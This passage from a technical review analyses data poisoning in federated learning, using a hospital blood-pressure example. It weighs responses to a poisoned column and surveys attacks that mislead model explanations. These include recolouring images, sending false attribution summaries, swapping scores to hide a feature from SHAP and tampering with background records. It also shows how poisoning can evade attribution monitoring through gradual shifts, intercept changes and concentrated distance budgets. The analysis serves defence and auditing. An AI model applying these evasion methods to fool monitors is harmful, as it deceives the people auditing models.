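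Timing can also help. If the shift began the week the hospital bought new monitors, the monitors are a good first thing to check. If several hospitals with the same supplier show the shift, a shared device or software update is more plausible than an attack, though coordinated attackers could produce the same pattern. Whether the shift is sudden or gradual does not show whether an attack or drift caused it. Jagtani and colleagues simulated both sudden and gradual shifts without an attacker.

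A large attribution may also come from a flaw that was already in the data. In the medical network dataset used by Almohammadi and colleagues, the attacker's hardware address alone identifies every attack. They removed that column because the model would otherwise learn to recognise one machine instead of how attacks behave. A model trained with the column would rely on it almost completely, and it would look very suspicious to anyone comparing attributions with those of a model trained without it, even though nobody had poisoned it.

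Federated training can cause large attribution shifts too. In the comparison by Robalino-Díaz and colleagues, federated training on unpoisoned data sharply raised the attributions of the median and mean of the TCP flags. An attribution shift is therefore best treated as a reason to inspect the source records. The hospital could compare a random sample of its table with the original device readings, which would at least show whether the column is wrong.

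### What to do with a suspected column

Removing the altered column from the model can do more damage than the poison. Suppose two of ten hospitals have altered the clinic reading, every hospital trains fully, and the outcome's random part has a variance of 1. The table shows how far the squared error stays above its clean value of 1 under each response to the poisoning.

| Response | Clinic reading has noise of variance 1 | Clinic reading has a flipped sign |
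|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.008 | 0.160 |
| Remove the clinic reading from all hospitals | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Ignore only the two hospitals' clinic weights | 0.014 | 0 |
| Have the two hospitals enter the mean | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Have the two hospitals predict it from the home reading | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude the two hospitals | 0 | 0 |

Removing the clinic reading everywhere increases the error by 36%, because the home reading only partly replaces it. This is 46 times the harm done by the noise and more than twice that done by the sign flip. Removing a column makes more sense when it adds little to the others, like the inputs that Almohammadi and colleagues dropped with almost no loss of performance.

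Ignoring only the suspect hospitals' weights for the altered column nearly doubles the harm from the noise. Their larger weights for the home reading had compensated for their smaller weights for the clinic reading, and this response removes the smaller clinic weights but keeps the larger home weights. A server that corrects only part of an update should therefore correct the whole group of correlated columns.

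If the cause is innocent, the hospitals can repair the data themselves. Entering the mean for every patient makes the model rely too much on the home reading. A better repair is to predict each clinic reading from the home reading, using a formula fitted at the other hospitals. The repaired records are then consistent with the correct weights, so training can reach those weights. Dishonest hospitals can't be relied on to repair their data, so the server has to exclude them. The zeros in the table don't account for the loss of their records, which matters most if their patients differ from everyone else's.

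When nobody can tell which hospital is responsible, a more robust aggregation rule is an alternative. *Auditing Explanation Faithfulness in Privacy-Preserving Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026 preprint, not peer reviewed) tested a strong attack on the updates themselves. With plain averaging, the model's performance score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The attributions also became less faithful, as the gap between the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked features fell from 0.58 to 0.21. Trimmed mean, a more robust rule, preserved both the performance and the attributions. After a strong attack with plain averaging, it may therefore be safer to look for the altered column in a model from an earlier round.

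Removing a column makes more sense if it contains a trigger, because the trigger may add nothing to ordinary predictions. In the experiment with the poisoned pixel, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* compared models with and without access to the pixel. Accuracy on clean test images was 86.0% with the pixel and 85.5% without it. On the poisoned training data, removing the pixel lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 77.5%, presumably because the model could no longer reproduce the labels the attacker had planted.

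If the column is too useful to remove, a server with clean records can try fine-pruning instead. Spelter and colleagues used the trigger they had found to choose which neurons to prune. This usually cut the attack's success rate to between 1% and 3%. But the attack still succeeded 26% of the time on a model trained with 0.005% poisoned data, the lowest share at which it had reached 100% before pruning. The server should test the trigger again after pruning.

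## Can an attacker mislead the explanations themselves?

The checks so far assume that attributions reflect what the model does with honest records. An attacker could poison training to change the attributions without reducing accuracy, send the server false summaries, or tamper with the records and predictions that the explanation software uses. Each of these attacks has worked in some experimental setting, but none of the experiments poisoned a chosen column of a federated table.

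### Colour changes that move an image model's explanations

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) trained federated image classifiers in which malicious clients recoloured their training pictures but kept the correct labels. The clients chose colours that changed the model's Grad-CAM heat maps as much as possible without changing its predictions. These heat maps explain a prediction by highlighting the regions of a picture that most influence it.

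The experiments used four datasets: two of everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), one of animals, and one of outdoor scenes with and without fire. The table shows how many of the pixels highlighted most strongly in the clean model's map also appeared highlighted in the poisoned model's map after 50 rounds.

| Dataset | 10% malicious clients | 30% malicious clients | 50% malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
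| CIFAR-10 | 66.3% | 41.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 41.4% | 40.7% |
| Animals-10 | 69.8% | 47.5% | 39.6% |
| Fire | 70.9% | 49.8% | 41.3% |

The effect grew during training. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, the overlap was still 72.4% after 20 rounds. Three robust aggregation rules, including trimmed mean and median, gave only partial protection. In one comparison, they raised the overlap from 41% to 58–59%.

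Riya and colleagues claim in their abstract that accuracy stayed above 96%, but this figure appears to measure how many predictions stayed the same, not how many were correct. Even without an attack, the federated models classified only 70.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 61.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. After 50 rounds with malicious clients, between 94.9% and 98.7% of predictions were unchanged. They give no clear figure for accuracy against the correct labels.

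They also don't show how much the heat maps differ between two clean training runs. Their clean models have an overlap of exactly 100%, which suggests that they compared each model with itself. Some of the change with 10% malicious clients could be ordinary variation between runs, but it is hard to explain the steady decline in overlap as that share rises to 30% that way.

### Would this work on a table?

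The malicious clients recoloured whole pictures, which is closer to altering every column of a table than to altering one. Tables have no colours, and Grad-CAM works only on image networks. The attack did change explanations from Integrated Gradients, which also works on tables, but Riya and colleagues did not test SHAP.

The underlying weakness does exist in tables. When two columns carry similar information, a model can shift its reliance from one to the other and make nearly the same predictions. Suppose two standardised columns have a correlation of $\rho$, and an attacker moves an amount $d$ of weight from one to the other. If the model started at its best weights, the squared error rises by

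$$2d^2(1-\rho)$$

In the earlier example with clinic and home blood pressure readings, the correct weights were 1 and 0. Changing them to 0.5 and 0.5 halves the clinic reading's attribution. This adds 0.10 to a squared error of 1 if the readings have a correlation of 0.8, but only 0.01 if the correlation is 0.98. An attacker can therefore move attributions with almost no increase in error, but only between near-duplicate columns.

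Grouping such columns limits the deception. When the two readings have a correlation of 0.98, the typical size of their joint contribution falls by only 0.5%, so the server can detect that the model still uses the same information.

A server that monitors attributions can detect an attack like this, because the attack changes them. Riya and colleagues suggest monitoring explanations on held-out images as a defence. The greater danger is that the change points to the wrong column. When a hospital replaces its clinic readings with their mean, the weight of the home readings shifts, so an attacker who understood this could lead investigators to a column that wasn't poisoned.

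### False attribution summaries

If the hospitals explain the global model on their own records, a malicious one can lie about the result. Suppose the true score for blood pressure is 0.30 at all ten hospitals. If one reports 0, the average falls to 0.27, the same drop as in the earlier noise attack, although nobody has altered a record. The median stays at 0.30.

A hospital that poisoned its column can also report the same scores as the honest hospitals. This hides which hospital is responsible, but the damage still shows in the honest hospitals' scores because all the hospitals are explaining the same global model. In the earlier one-feature example, the honest hospitals' scores fell under both the noise attack and the sign flip.

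*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* tests false summaries on handwritten digits, with each of the 784 pixels as a feature. Malicious clients exaggerated the importance of a fixed target, regardless of what their data showed. The paper's system, xFedAlign, takes the median of the clients' summaries for each pixel, while one competing system averages them.

The test measured the share of the 128 most important pixels that changed. It also measured drift, the average divergence between each client's explanation and the global one, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

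| Poisoned clients | Top pixels changed, averaging | Top pixels changed, xFedAlign | Rise in drift, averaging | Rise in drift, xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.0010 | 0.0000 |
| 20% | 38.3% | 1.6% | 0.0039 | 0.0016 |
| 30% | 38.3% | 21.1% | 0.0074 | 0.0049 |
| 40% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 0.0113 | 0.0087 |

xFedAlign resisted the attack well with 20% of clients poisoned but lost its advantage in the top pixels at 40%. Drift rose very little even when 49 of the top 128 pixels had changed, so a server that checked only whether clients agreed with the global explanation could miss a large manipulation.

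These results do not isolate the effect of false summaries. The top pixels changed by exactly the same amounts in a system whose clients never share their explanations, so false summaries can't be the whole cause. Malicious clients may also alter their training data in the attack the paper describes. The federation had eight clients, so 10% of them would be less than one client, and the paper does not explain the rounding.

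The paper used three tabular datasets, on income, credit and card fraud, only to measure accuracy and the quality of explanations without an attack. It leaves attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

xFedAlign could even make a malicious client harder to identify, because it trains clients to bring their explanations closer to the global one. This reduces the differences a server would look for. The training affects only a small surrogate that imitates each client's model, so a server that explained the models themselves would avoid the problem.

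### Tampering with predictions and background records

SHAP software runs a model on many modified records and measures how the predictions change. Someone who controls those records or predictions can change the attributions without altering the model's training.

In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) studied an attacker who sits between a model and its auditor. The attacker ranks people by their predicted scores, then repeatedly swaps the scores of men and women who rank close together. The set of scores stays the same, but sex appears to influence who gets which score less than it did before.

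They tested this on diabetes data from 520 patients and loan data from 1,000 applicants, using logistic regression and neural networks. In their plots for the diabetes data, the SHAP attribution of sex was effectively zero after the attack for both kinds of model.

The effect on fairness measures was less consistent than Khan and Khan claim. For logistic regression on the diabetes data, one setting reduced the gap between the sexes in favourable predictions from 0.47 to −0.01, but widened the gap in error rates, by one measure, from 0.03 to −0.26. For the neural network on the credit data, five of the six settings widened the gap in favourable predictions.

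*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) compared six attacks on explanations of tabular models that detect phishing, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. The four attacks designed to hide a chosen feature mostly succeeded, while the two that altered the record being explained mostly failed.

In the phishing data, use of a secure web connection was the second most important feature. One form of score swapping moved it to the bottom of the SHAP ranking, but two other forms left its importance visible. Another attack used a model that detected the artificial records SHAP creates and applied a harmless set of rules to them. This attack hid the chosen feature in every dataset.

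Another attack changed only the background records. For logistic regression on the intrusion data, it reduced the importance of failed logins by 200%, which means the attribution reversed sign. The linear formula shows how this can happen. If a blood pressure coefficient is 0.02 and the explained patients average 150 mmHg, the average attribution is 0.4 when the background average is 130 and −0.4 when it is 170.

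The remaining successful attack fine-tuned the model to mislead LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model around one prediction. It cut the relevance of failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14, but also lowered the model's F1 score from 82.1% to 76.9%. F1 scores on the other datasets barely changed.

The attacks on individual records did much worse. One never succeeded on three of the datasets and succeeded for 8% of records on the fourth. The other is called data poisoning, but it alters the record being explained, not the training data. It barely changed the feature ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92.

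Mia and Pritom suggest using federated learning to protect against fine-tuning attacks, because an attacker would find it harder to alter the global model's parameters. They did not test this. Averaging dilutes one client's changes, but federated learning also gives more parties a chance to tamper with the model, because every client helps train it.

A federation could be more exposed to biased background records. In the shared background proposed by Ducange and colleagues, every client contributes a summary of its own data. If one of ten equal hospitals added 50 mmHg to its readings, the background average would rise from 130 to 135. The attribution for a patient with a reading of 150 would then fall from 0.4 to 0.3, even if the model had not changed. The server could still compare the hospitals' linear models, since they would share a background.

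### Perturbed test records and the Explainability Stability Index

SHAP attributions can also change because an attacker alters the records a finished model receives. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, introduced the Explainability Stability Index (ESI) to describe this on four tables of phishing websites and network traffic. They perturbed each feature by up to $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.3$ standard deviations and measured $\bar D(\varepsilon)$, the average change in attributions at perturbation size $\varepsilon$:

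$$\text{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

A low value means that even small perturbations cause most of the final change. The index ranged from about 0.06 to 0.16 for XGBoost and from 0.14 to 0.29 for random forests. These values come from single runs.

Attributions could change while predictions stayed stable. Under one attack on the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 0.980 across perturbation sizes, compared with 0.981 on clean records. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in financial models, where the apparent importance of features could shift substantially while performance stayed within a few percentage points. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) also measures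 this drift as the average absolute change in SHAP values.

Rajhans and Khawarev explicitly exclude poisoning. They keep the model fixed and change the records, while a server looking for poisoned training data keeps the reference records fixed and compares models.

The index would also be a poor detector of poisoning. In a linear model, moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ changes the attribution of feature $j$ by $|w_j|\varepsilon$. The average change therefore rises linearly with $\varepsilon$, and the index is 0.5 whatever the weights are. Poisoning that halved or reversed the weight of blood pressure would not change it. Rajhans and Khawarev warn that the index describes the shape of the drift, not its size.

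### What remains if the server computes the attributions

A server that explains each hospital's model on its own private reference records removes several of these opportunities.

| Manipulation | Hospitals compute attributions | Server computes attributions on private records |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training to move attributions | possible | possible |
| Sending false summaries | possible | impossible |
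| Altering background or reference records | possible | requires access to the server |
| Altering the predictions that SHAP uses | possible | requires access to the server |
| Training a model to behave differently on SHAP's artificial records | possible | possible in principle |

The last attack would be harder in federated averaging than in the experiments by Mia and Pritom. Their attacker could add a separate detector to the model, but a client has to use the same architecture as everyone else, so a neural network would have to learn the behaviour during training. Conditional SHAP uses more realistic records, which might be harder to recognise.

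An attacker who knew the reference records could compute the same attributions as the server and adjust its update before sending it, so the records need to be private. The attacker could do this if the server used a public dataset or the record of zeros that SHERPA allows. Even with private records, a hospital could probably estimate the attributions from its own patients' data. This protection also requires the server to see each hospital's model, which secure aggregation prevents.

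### Attackers who know that attributions are watched

Singh and colleagues tested their SHAP-based defence against an attacker that knew about it and poisoned the model while keeping the attributions within a set distance of those from the previous round. This constrained attack reduced accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% without the constraint. This suggests watching attributions can limit an attack, though the remaining loss is large. No published experiment appears to test an attacker that alters one column of a table while keeping its attributions in the normal range.

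An attacker can sometimes poison a model effectively without shifting feature importance, although Singh and colleagues conclude otherwise. In a linear model, changing the intercept raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk without changing any attribution, because the formula $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ does not include the intercept. A server that checked only average absolute attributions would also miss a flip in the sign of $w_j$.

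A limit on the total distance also allows a large change in one feature's attribution. With 40 equally important features, an honest device with Singh and colleagues' average stability score of 0.89 is as far from the reference as a device whose attributions are all 11% too small. An attacker that could edit its update directly might use the same distance to shrink blood pressure's attribution by 70% and leave the other 39 unchanged. A separate check on each feature's attribution would easily catch this.

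If the server compares each round only with the previous one, an attacker can also avoid detection by poisoning the data gradually. Suppose two of ten equal hospitals reverse a few more blood pressure readings each round, so that the global weight falls by 1% per round. If the score starts at 0.30 and its clean standard deviation is 0.01, no single change exceeds a third of a standard deviation. After 30 rounds, the two hospitals have reversed about 65% of their readings and the weight is 26% lower. Comparing the score with a trusted baseline from before the attack would show a drop of almost eight standard deviations.

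Even with a fixed baseline, an attacker can do some harm without being flagged. The earlier fall in the blood pressure score from 0.30 to 0.27 is just below the Bonferroni threshold for 40 features, but it can noticeably lower the predicted risk for patients with very high blood pressure.
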